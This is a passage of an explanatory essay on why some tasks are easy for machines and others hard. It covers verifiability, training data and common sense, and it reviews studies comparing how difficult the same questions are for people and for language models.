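over N people, where pᵢ is the prediction for person i and yᵢ is what happened. In the simplest case, S is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Take ten parolees with identical records, and suppose that seven out of ten men with such records stay out of trouble. A formula predicts success for all ten and gets seven right. A psychiatrist who thinks three of them will fail, but picks the three no better than chance, gets 5.8 right on average. To beat the formula, the psychiatrist has to be right about more than half of the men he singles out.

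Meehl described how an expert might beat a formula. In his example, a formula correctly gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on any given Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the formula. In practice, such exceptions seem to be too rare to change the averages, or experts see exceptions where there are none. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included clinical interviews, where one would expect such exceptions to turn up.

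Recht calls the contest a "rigged game", which is a little unfair, because a parole board that decides thousands of cases should care about how well it does on average. But Meehl's result applies only to closed tasks, in which the forecaster chooses from a short list of outcomes. Meehl thought open-ended questions needed a clinician.

Kahneman and Klein expected algorithms to have a clear advantage over people where cues are either weak or nearly perfect. People are too inconsistent when cues are weak, as in predicting which borrowers will default, and their attention occasionally lapses when cues are nearly perfect, as in running an airport's automatic trains. That left skilled people safest where cues are strong but complicated. Since 2009, machines that learn from examples have become good at these tasks too, starting with images. Kahneman and Klein's account still holds for tasks with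 no regularity. A machine can't learn a pattern that isn't there, so more training won't make it good at picking shares from public information.

### Plentiful examples

The patterns in photographs are too complicated for a formula with 21 inputs, and a machine needs a great many examples to learn them. In 2010 the best programs mislabelled more than 30% of the pictures in a standard collection called ImageNet. By 2017 they mislabelled less than 3%, compared with about 5% for people. *What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) reports these figures and notes that in many areas accuracy kept improving as the number of examples grew.

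A program's accuracy also depends on where the answers it learns from come from. A program that learns from dermatologists' opinions will tend to repeat their mistakes, while one that learns from biopsy results can become more accurate than the dermatologists. Chess and Go are unusual because a computer can simulate them perfectly and produce millions of games, each with a known result.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell listed large data sets among eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. They said the criteria applied to the methods of the time, and nine years later some hold up much better than others.

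| The task suits machine learning if… (2017) | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| It has well-defined inputs and outputs | Looser: language models accept vague requests |
| Large digital data sets exist, or somebody can create them | Still important |
| It has clear feedback, goals and measures | Still important, and now central to training |
| It needs no long reasoning that depends on background knowledge or common sense | Out of date for mathematics and much programming |
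| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Partly out of date: models explain their answers, though not always accurately |
| Errors are tolerable and nobody needs a provably correct answer | Out of date where a computer can reject wrong answers |
| The pattern doesn't change quickly | Still helps |
| It needs no dexterity or mobility | Largely holds |

The criteria for what training requires have held up better than those for what a trained machine can't do. The main exception is the limit on dexterity, which Brynjolfsson and Mitchell attributed mostly to the state of robot hardware.

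Brynjolfsson (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, applied the criteria to 18,156 tasks from US occupations. Most occupations included some suitable tasks, but few consisted entirely of them. The paper also predicted that the most affected occupations would not be the ones that earlier automation had changed. That prediction looks right, since clerks and factory workers had lost most from hand-written programs, while language models are most useful to people who write and program for a living.

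The amount of available data explains some otherwise odd results. A model can write a competent essay about laundry more easily than a robot can do the laundry, because people have been publishing text for centuries but until recently hardly anyone recorded how hands fold a shirt. A shortage of data can be temporary, as Sunday's sensor gloves show, so a forecast based on data has to consider how much it would cost to collect more as well as how much exists.

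### Results a computer can check

Examples are less important if a machine can produce its own attempts and get a reliable score for each. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that the most informative question about a job in the 1980s was whether somebody could specify the steps. For systems that learn, he thinks the best guide to what AI will automate is whether a computer can verify the result. He says the task must be resettable, so that the system can start again after a failure; efficient, so that the system can make a great many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can score each attempt.

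In programming, for example, a model might write 100 versions of a program, which software then runs against a set of tests. If five pass, reinforcement learning makes programs like those five more likely, and perhaps eight pass next time. Nobody has to write a correct program or read the failures. If none of the 100 pass, however, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

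Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, makes a similar argument in more detail. Jason Wei, another AI researcher, starts from the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. For adding two 900-digit numbers, checking takes about as long as doing the sum. For some tasks, checking is much harder: anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it improves health takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions:

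- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
- The score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The score can rank solutions, and doesn't just pass or fail them.

People can improve a task's position on this list by doing some work in advance. A computer can instantly mark answers to a competition problem if it has an answer key, or to a programming problem if it has a good set of tests.

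Karpathy's list includes a condition missing from Wei's, that the task can be reset for another attempt. A computer game is easy to reset, but a robot that breaks a glass needs a new one, and a negotiator can't make the other side forget the last offer. This helps explain why a task such as tidying a room can be slow to learn even though the result is obvious.

Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he notes that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular unless it meets the first four conditions. If researchers mostly build benchmarks from checkable tasks, most solved benchmarks will be checkable whether or not the law is true, which is the same kind of selection effect that Narayanan described. The law also covers only easily checked tasks that are "possible to solve", an important qualification because a task can be easy to check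 but impractical to solve. Encryption works because a computer can test a proposed key immediately but has no practical way to find the right one.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are a better test because people had failed to find them for decades. VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it in November, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument. In December Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether certain operations on infinite-dimensional spaces always map some smaller part of the space into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a model found the argument, Anthropic's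 researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checkers.

Karpathy's and Wei's explanations fit the evidence well. Two of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's criteria would have ruled out research mathematics, because it needs long chains of reasoning and provably correct answers, but a proof in Lean meets Wei's first four conditions almost perfectly.

Proof doesn't meet the fifth condition, because a proof is either valid or it isn't. Wei suggests averaging over many problems, which works for training in general. On a single famous problem, though, every attempt fails until one succeeds, so the checker can't distinguish the failures that came close from the rest. The models must have become good at proofs on problems they could sometimes solve, and then applied that skill to harder ones. Checkability can explain how they acquired the skill, but not why it extended as far as it did.

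The timing is also hard to explain by checking alone. Computer proof checkers date from the late 1960s, but for most of the period since, machines proved little that mathematicians cared about. They lacked a source of promising attempts, which eventually came from language models trained on a vast amount of human writing, including mathematics. The proofs are therefore evidence for the importance of data as well as checking. A checker also cannot determine whether a theorem is interesting or whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and people still had to choose the problems.

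Karpathy later added that developers' attention matters too. A company has to choose to build the practice environment, and it will start with tasks that customers pay for or researchers care about. This makes the account more realistic but harder to test, because whenever a model is bad at a checkable task, a defender can say that nobody has trained it on that task yet. The obvious test is to train a model on a neglected task and see how quickly it improves.

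Checking also matters once a machine is in use. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that whether machines will take over a task now depends on whether it can be measured rather than whether it is routine. They point out that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a user can check in seconds.

In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) separates producing a piece of work from judging whether it is right. Suppose a computer can check 20% of a firm's output automatically, and staff have time to check half of the rest. Together they check 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, of the output. If AI doubles the output and the staff stay the same, they can check only a quarter of the rest, and the total falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. Gan scored 19,265 work tasks by how much they involve producing rather than judging. White-collar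 occupations that involve more producing have grown more slowly since 2012, but the gap didn't change noticeably after 2022, so it isn't good evidence of an effect of AI.

### Common sense

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that most adults share and rarely state. The computer scientist Ernest Davis describes it as what a typical seven-year-old knows about the world. Almost everyone who has written about the limits of machines cites a lack of common sense, including Autor in 2014, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell in 2017, and Karpathy, who names the need for it among the things that make a task lag behind.

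An open-ended task requires common sense because nobody has decided in advance which facts are relevant. A robot waiter that picks up a broken glass shouldn't pour wine into it, even if its instructions never mention broken glasses. Similarly, in Meehl's broken-leg example, the formula for predicting cinema visits could have included a variable for broken legs, but then it would also need one for snowstorms, funerals and a fire at the cinema. In a closed task, the designer has already decided which facts are relevant. Chess needs no common sense because the rules guarantee that nothing off the board affects the game.

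The most determined attempt to supply the knowledge by hand was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team wrote everyday facts in formal logic so that a program could reason from them. Typical entries were that people stay dead once they have died and that a thing can't be in two places at once. The project ran for about four decades and accumulated millions of such statements. It had some specialised commercial uses but never produced a program with anything like a child's general understanding.

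Polanyi's paradox explains a good part of the failure. Lenat's team was trying to state knowledge that people hold without stating it, so they could never tell what they had left out. Many of the statements also had exceptions. Birds fly, unless they are penguins, have a broken wing or are in a small cage. Logic handles statements that are always true much better than statements that are usually true, and most common-sense statements are only usually true. Each unusual situation is rare, but there are so many that one turns up most days. A program with millions of facts also has to work out which few matter at the moment.

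Language models got much further than Cyc without anyone writing the facts down for them. People rarely write that glass is fragile and floors are hard, but they reveal this kind of common sense all the time while talking about other things, for example when they mention dropping a glass and having to sweep up. By learning to predict such sentences, a model learns a good deal about what usually happens. It also learns the exceptions, roughly in proportion to how often people mention them, which Cyc's logic couldn't easily do.

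Standard examples of machines' difficulty with common sense used to come from translation. German needs different verbs for "the electrician is working" and "the telephone is working", so a translator has to know that electricians do jobs and telephones function. Current models handle sentences like these easily. They still make mistakes that few adults would make, and controlled experiments are the best way to find out when. But writers in the 2010s were wrong to assume that machines would need a completely new method to acquire common sense.

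### A forecast from 2013

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne combined several of these ideas in *The Future of Employment* (2013), which famously estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. The estimate rested on three "engineering bottlenecks", kinds of work they expected to remain hard to automate for a decade or two: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Occupations that needed little of any of the three counted as high-risk.

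Machines now recognise objects well, but fine work with the fingers is still difficult for robots, especially in cramped or untidy places. Frey and Osborne treated perception and manipulation as a single bottleneck to automation, and their prediction has held for manipulation but not for object recognition.

Creative intelligence has held up worst as a barrier to automation. Frey and Osborne measured it by how much originality and knowledge of the fine arts an occupation needs. In 2017 Brynjolfsson and Mitchell described design software that had produced a heat exchanger better than any human design. The software could do this because users could specify the weight, strength and cooling rate, and a simulator could test each design. Proving an open theorem is also original by ordinary standards, and there is a definite test of whether a proof is correct. Machines also produce many novels and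 paintings, but there is no such test for these, so their quality is a matter of opinion.

Social intelligence covered persuasion, negotiation, reading other people's reactions, and caring for them. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought some of this would suit machines well, because companies have transcripts of thousands of sales chats and know which ones ended in a sale. Many people now ask chatbots for personal advice. Caring for somebody in person suits machines less well, partly because it needs a body.

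Within each bottleneck, then, machines have advanced furthest on the parts that people had recorded in bulk or could score automatically. Frey and Osborne sorted tasks by the human faculty they seemed to need, which was probably a mistake. Designing a heat exchanger and writing a novel both take creativity, but they are very different learning problems for a machine.

### Five tasks compared

The table below rates five tasks on the five properties. "High" means the property favours the machine. The ratings are rough judgements, and someone else might rate a few of them one step higher or lower.

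| Task | Explicit rules | Regularity and feedback | Examples | Checking by computer | Freedom from common sense | Machines in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | High | High | High: unlimited | High | High | Far ahead of people |
| Chess | Medium: rules for legal moves, not for good ones | High | High: unlimited through self-play | High | High | Far ahead of people |
| Reading a mammogram | Low | Medium: real signs, slow feedback | High: large archives | Medium: needs a biopsy or years of follow-up | Medium | Competitive with specialists |
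| Folding laundry | Low | Medium: cloth varies a lot | Low, but growing | Medium: visible result, slow attempts | Medium | Slower than people, increasingly reliable |
| Arguing a legal case | Low: written law, disputed application | Low | Medium: many documents, few clear lessons | Low | Low | Good at some parts, hard to score overall |

All five accounts agree about multiplication, and they nearly agree about chess. The other three tasks are more useful for telling the accounts apart.

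In mammography, slow feedback can handicap people more than machines. A radiologist may not find out for years whether a scan that looked clear was clear, and by then has forgotten it. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, that is a poor way to acquire skill. A hospital archive stores each scan with its eventual outcome, so a machine can learn from ten years of results in a few days. Wei's condition that checking should take seconds therefore applies to the training run, however long the outcomes originally took to emerge.

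The accounts disagree about why robots struggle to fold laundry. Folding is fairly close to chess if the main consideration is whether the result can be checked, since a camera can show whether a shirt is folded. Karpathy's efficiency condition explains most of the difference between the two tasks, because a chess program can play millions of games in the time a robot takes to fold a few thousand shirts. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell would add the lack of recorded examples and the clumsiness of robot hands. If data is the main obstacle, robots should improve quickly as companies collect more of it, but if the hands are, progress will depend on better hardware.

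The data and checking explanations disagree most sharply about legal argument. Lawyers have produced an enormous amount of text, so if performance depends on data, models should argue well. If it depends on checking, they should argue badly, because legal arguments lack a quick score, as Narayanan pointed out, and nobody can rerun a trial with a different closing speech. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell divided legal work into tasks, and expected machines to be good at sorting relevant documents and poor at interviewing witnesses or devising a winning strategy. Models now draft legal arguments fluently, which gives the data explanation some support. The quality of those arguments is much harder to establish, for the same reasons that it is hard to train a model to improve them.

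## Do people and models find the same questions hard?

Narayanan objected that nobody had measured how hard the same tasks are for people and for machines. Researchers have started to do this for written questions. They give the same set of questions to a group of people and a group of models, then rank the questions for each group by how often that group gets them wrong. They check how closely the two rankings agree. Under the broadest version of Moravec's paradox, whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, so the rankings would run in opposite directions.

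### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five items.

| Item | People wrong | Models wrong | Rank for people | Rank for models | d² |
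|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 25% | 5% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 40% | 50% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 60% | 45% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 85% | 90% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. That is a high correlation, but with five items a random ordering would give a value at least that high one time in 15. One odd item can also change the result completely. If the models had ranked B, C, D and E in the same order as people did but failed most often on A, ρ would be 0.

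Spearman's rank correlation doesn't depend on how well people or models did overall. Models could get twice as many items right as people, and the correlation would still be 1 if the items had the same order of difficulty for both.

Counting wrong answers has a drawback: the count depends on who took the test. Item response theory, which test designers developed for school and university exams, estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a right answer is

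P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Software finds the values that best fit all the answers, so an item doesn't look easy just because only strong models attempted it. Fuller versions add a number for how sharply each item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared that number across translations of the same school maths problems and found an average correlation of only 0.10. Some of what the theory measures therefore seems to depend on how somebody worded the question.

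### Results from below zero to 0.93

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found almost no relationship between how hard questions are for models and how hard they are for people. They used the answers of more than 4,000 models to estimate how hard each question was for models, in six sets of 756 to 12,032 questions on science, maths and reasoning. They compared these estimates with signs that a question is hard for people, such as its school grade, its length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were close to zero, but they ranged from −0.28, for answer length in a broad set of exam questions, to 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition maths problems. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in one set of maths problems and −0.08 in another.

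But none of these signs measures how often people get questions wrong. Kordi and colleagues also found that the signs don't consistently agree with one another, so they can't all be good measures of how hard people find a question. Expert opinion can be a reasonable substitute for test results. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compared experts' difficulty labels with US schoolchildren's results in national maths tests, and pupils got more of the "easy" questions right than the "hard" ones. GPT-4o was much worse at judging difficulty. When the researchers asked it what percentage of pupils would answer each question correctly, its predictions had a correlation of 0.01 to 0.15 with the real percentages.

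The best data on people's errors come from the New York Times Spelling Bee, in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters, always including the one in the centre. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) gave 58 of these puzzles to models from three families in 39 configurations. For each of the 2,710 answers, they knew how many of 10,000 players had found it, though some players had used the game's hints. The correlations between how hard the words were for people and for models ranged from 0.28 to 0.42.

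The exceptions include "data", "loll" and "acai", which 83% to 91% of players found but 94% to 98% of the model configurations missed. A shortage of examples can't explain why models missed "data", which must appear in the training text millions of times. Tuck and Verma suspect that models favour words with typical letter patterns. Word length also affected some small models much more than people. From the shortest words to the longest, the success rate of these models fell by a factor of up to 71, while that of people fell by a factor of 1.3.

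Agreement is even weaker for translation. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) used texts that a human translator and four models had translated for a 2024 competition, with quality scores from human raters. It measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs of items that are in the same order in two rankings, minus the share in opposite orders. The correlations between the human translator and each model ranged from 0.109 to 0.137, which means roughly 56% of pairs were in the same order. Kendall's measure usually gives lower numbers than Spearman's on the same data. However, correlations between the models were also low, at 0.151 to 0.221, so the low correlations with the human translator are weak evidence of a difference between people and machines.

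Dutch word puzzles show that a model can do far better than people even when the order of difficulty is much the same for both. For *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote puzzles with three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession all lead to *advocaat*. Three of nine native speakers answered each of the 200 test puzzles, and 54% of their answers were right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each of three models solved, grouped by how many of the three people solved them.

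| Model | No person right (43 puzzles) | One right (47) | Two right (53) | All three right (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4 | 50.0 | 68.6 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 |

All three models did better on the puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of those that nobody had solved. van Noord and Voors looked through these puzzles and found no single cause. People may have given up too soon, since the best annotator to attempt the whole test left blank 47 of the 78 puzzles they failed. The model may also have relied on memory, because the clues came from Dutch Wikipedia, and a simple keyword search through the source entries found the right word for 69% of the puzzles.

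Among the studies that measured how well people did, the two with the highest correlations compared averages over groups of items. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models on standard tests for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The tasks included judging how similar two sentences are and ordering search results by relevance. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the correlation between human and model scores was 0.52. The human scores came from the researchers, one or two of whom did 20 to 50 items per task. Some of the low scores reflect poor answer keys. When the task was to name the emotion in a message, people matched the official label only 45.8% of the time and often disagreed with each other. One message was "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous", which doesn't clearly express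 any one emotion.

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, found no such link in a similar task, marking children's short answers. He pooled 890 results from studies in which language models did the marking. He measured how hard each question was for human markers by how well they agreed, and found that this had no detectable effect on how well the models marked it. But the results covered only ten questions, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

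*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) reported the highest figure, 0.93. The study tested seven sentence structures that people often misread. For example, after reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", many people wrongly answer that the man hunted the deer. Ten people answered each question, and each person saw only one sentence, a word at a time, with five seconds to respond. Participants got 28.3% right on average, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

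The correlation of 0.93 is for OpenAI's o4-mini, the closest match among 31 models. Its ranking of the seven structures differs from people's by only two swaps of neighbouring structures. GPT-5 answered more of the questions correctly, but its published averages give a correlation of only about 0.7. Each average covers dozens of sentences, so the result shows that people and o4-mini had trouble with the same structures, but not that they misread the same individual sentences.

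### Why the figures differ so much

Averaging raises a correlation because the peculiarities of single items cancel out. Having few people lowers it because luck then affects the human ranking. If half of all Dutch speakers could solve a puzzle, there would be a one-in-eight chance that three people would all fail it. If all 200 puzzles had been equally hard, about 19 would have gone unsolved by all three people by chance, compared with the actual 43. The counts in the table imply that only about 60% of the variation in human scores reflects real differences between puzzles, assuming the solvers were equally able. The expected correlation would then be only about 0.77, the square root of 0.6, even for a model whose errors perfectly followed the true human difficulty. The Spelling Bee has 10,000 players per puzzle, so luck in the human scores is much less able to explain its modest correlations.

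Ceiling effects also hide agreement between people and models about which questions are hard. In the translation competition, the best system for each language nearly always scored between 90 and 100 out of 100, so differences of a few marks determined which texts ranked as harder for it. Amouyal and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared difficult sentences with plainer versions. Weak models failed on both versions and very strong ones succeeded on both, so only models in between did better on the plainer version, as people do.

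The correlation also depends on the range of difficulty among the items. Suppose it is 0.8 over a set running from trivial to nearly impossible. If researchers keep only items from the middle and halve the spread of difficulty, the standard formula for this effect gives a correlation of about 0.55. Deliberate selection can even make the correlation negative, as it is across the categories of *Humanity's First Exam*, which consists of questions that people find easy.

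Except for averaging, these problems mostly make agreement between people and models look weaker than it is. The studies that measured people's errors on each item still found a positive but usually weak relationship between what people and models find hard. So for written questions, Moravec's paradox describes some striking exceptions, not the general rule. This evidence doesn't test Moravec's claim about seeing and moving, because reading tests and word puzzles require very little of either.

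### Shared difficulty without a shared cause

People and models can fail on the same question for different reasons. In the Dutch puzzles, both did better when the answer was a common word, with correlations of 0.34 for people and 0.45 for models. People may recall common words faster, while models have had more training examples of them. An error in the answer key can also produce agreement, because people and models both lose marks on the same question. Because language models learn from human writing, they may repeat a common mistake without having the limitation that first led people to make it.

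*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared how often people and models chose each wrong option in 502 multiple-choice reading questions. The correlation was 0.315, so models were somewhat more likely to choose the wrong options that people often chose, but many of their mistakes were different.

Amouyal and colleagues suggest that models do much better on some difficult sentences than others because the sentences are difficult for different reasons. Clauses nested inside clauses strain a person's working memory, and GPT-5 answered 98% of questions about sentences like that correctly. The sentence about the deer makes the reader abandon a first interpretation, and GPT-5 scored 32% on that structure without extended reasoning. The explanation is plausible, but Amouyal and colleagues call it a conjecture, and a ranking can't confirm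 it. Testing it would require varying the memory load and the misleading wording separately.

Even for models alone, difficulty may not be a single quantity. Kordi and colleagues divided each question set into ten levels, trained small models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and sometimes hurt performance on more distant ones. In one set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made models worse at the easy ones. That would be surprising if hard questions only required more of the same skill.

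### Rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method meant to describe what makes a question hard as well as how hard it is. GPT-4o read 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and rated each from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, following written descriptions with examples. Eleven scales cover skills such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

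The next step is to test a model on the questions and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues used only questions on which no other demand was higher, so that failing a chemistry question because of the arithmetic wouldn't count against a model's chemistry. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results, much like the one in the Rasch model, and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. On knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3.

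Abilities and demands can then be compared directly. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. Item response theory in its usual form can't make this forecast, because it estimates a question's difficulty from answers already given to that question.

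To predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program on the ratings, plus a measure of how easy each answer is to guess. They judged it by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The program scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it hadn't seen and 0.75 on entire benchmarks it hadn't seen. They also trained a language model to predict success from the text of each question. It scored 0.84 on familiar tasks too, but did worse than the small program on unfamiliar ones. It needed 300 hours of training for each model it predicted, while the small program needed four seconds.

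This looks at odds with the near-zero correlations that Kordi and colleagues found, since people wrote the ADeLe scales and can understand them. One reason is that 18 ratings contain far more information than a question's length or school grade. Another is that ADeLe's questions range from simple ones about dates to olympiad mathematics, and success is easier to predict across such a wide range.

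The ability profiles are also some evidence that different skills have different sources. Larger models mainly had more knowledge. Models trained to write out their reasoning were better at logic and quantitative problems, identifying relevant information, and modelling other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the last skill.

ADeLe covers only text, and its 15 models are old by now. The strongest, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, already got 84% of the questions right, and there were too few very hard questions to find where the best models fail. The ratings may also miss difficulties that people don't notice. "Data" would probably get low ratings as a Spelling Bee answer, so the method could easily predict success where nearly every model failed.

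*Scales++* (2025) uses the scales to choose small subsets of questions that make testing cheaper, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach from what models can do to what they tend to do. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) ties the levels to human success rates. If p is the proportion of the world's people who would answer a question correctly, the question's level is −log_B(p). With B set to 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2. Measured this way, current models were further ahead of people on knowledge than on other abilities.

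Finding p is difficult. Romero and colleagues had results from international school tests and other studies whose participants don't represent the world's population, so they asked a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. They could check such estimates only by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, which is a much smaller extrapolation.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a similar method to jobs, with about 20,000 test questions and two language models as raters. The researchers dropped two abilities because the models' ratings of how much of each a question required didn't agree. One was attention and inhibitory control, and the other was prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, which most office jobs require every day.

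## Tests built from things people find easy

Few of the researchers who compared people and models item by item chose questions because people find them easy. Other researchers start from tasks that look trivial and check whether the best models ever fail them. These tests are the most direct check on whether machines struggle with what people find easy, but they can go out of date within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, depending on the software around it.

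### How Google chose 544 questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often leading models fail at elementary tasks. The Google team started with silly mistakes by newly released models that people had shared on social media. They built a trial set of 500 questions and sorted it into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, putting a list in order or working out where an arrow points. Then they wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill.

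A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. The team also gave each candidate four times to each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. That bar is lower than it sounds, because a question that each of the five models got right 95% of the time would still have a 64% chance of producing an error in 20 attempts. One of the five was also Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model.

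For each seed, the team wrote four variants that changed the names, the order of the clauses or the picture but kept the task the same. In one family from the public part of the test, each question has a picture of coloured writing. One task is to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and another is to list the colour of every vowel in a phrase. Each variant also had to draw a wrong answer from at least one model, this time from a panel of seven. This produced 315 families of five questions.

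Four people then attempted each seed with pen and paper, without calculators, search engines, AI or even copy and paste. Kelly and colleagues dropped the 64 families whose seeds were solved by fewer than three of the four. They dropped another 115, nearly half of those left, after an audit found ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or variants that had changed the task. Simple questions with one indisputable answer are evidently hard to write. Removing one variant from each of the remaining 136 families left 544 questions, of which 316 include an image.

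### One attempt and sixteen attempts

Kelly and colleagues gave each question six times to 18 models, without tools. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of its attempts right.

Their main score is much stricter. It estimates how often a model would get 16 attempts in a row right, four on each of the four questions in a family. If a model got a question right c times out of six, the chance that four of those attempts, picked at random, are all correct is

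C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and zero for any fewer. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family therefore scores only 1/3 on it.

The table compares the actual scores of six of the models with what each would get if all its attempts had the same independent chance of success.

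| Model | Right on one attempt | All 16 right, if errors were independent | All 16 right, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the calculation is 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. Its actual score is far higher because its failures cluster on particular questions. It got about 73 of its 3,264 attempts wrong. A model that always failed the same 12 questions and always passed the other 532 would get 72 wrong, and if those 12 were in different families, it would score about 91%. GPT-6.2 Astra's results are close to this. Counting only the best of four attempts at each question raises its success rate by a tenth of a point, to 97.9%.

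A user can often fix scattered errors by asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, but that doesn't help with a question the model always gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions a model never got right, and the rest came from questions it got right only some of the time.

Failures cluster on single questions much more than on skills. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family of four, 61% to 85% of the time it failed only one and got the other three right on every attempt. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three questions, which were supposed to be equivalent, had 11 wrong attempts between them. The question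 most models failed had passed the audit, so it probably contains some difficulty that people don't notice.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models usually have the ability to do these tasks but don't use it consistently. Their evidence is that nearly every model gets at least one of the 16 attempts right in nearly every family. But a model can pass that test in a family by solving one question, even if it always fails another. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors are on questions it never solved, and it seems fairer to say that it can't do those questions.

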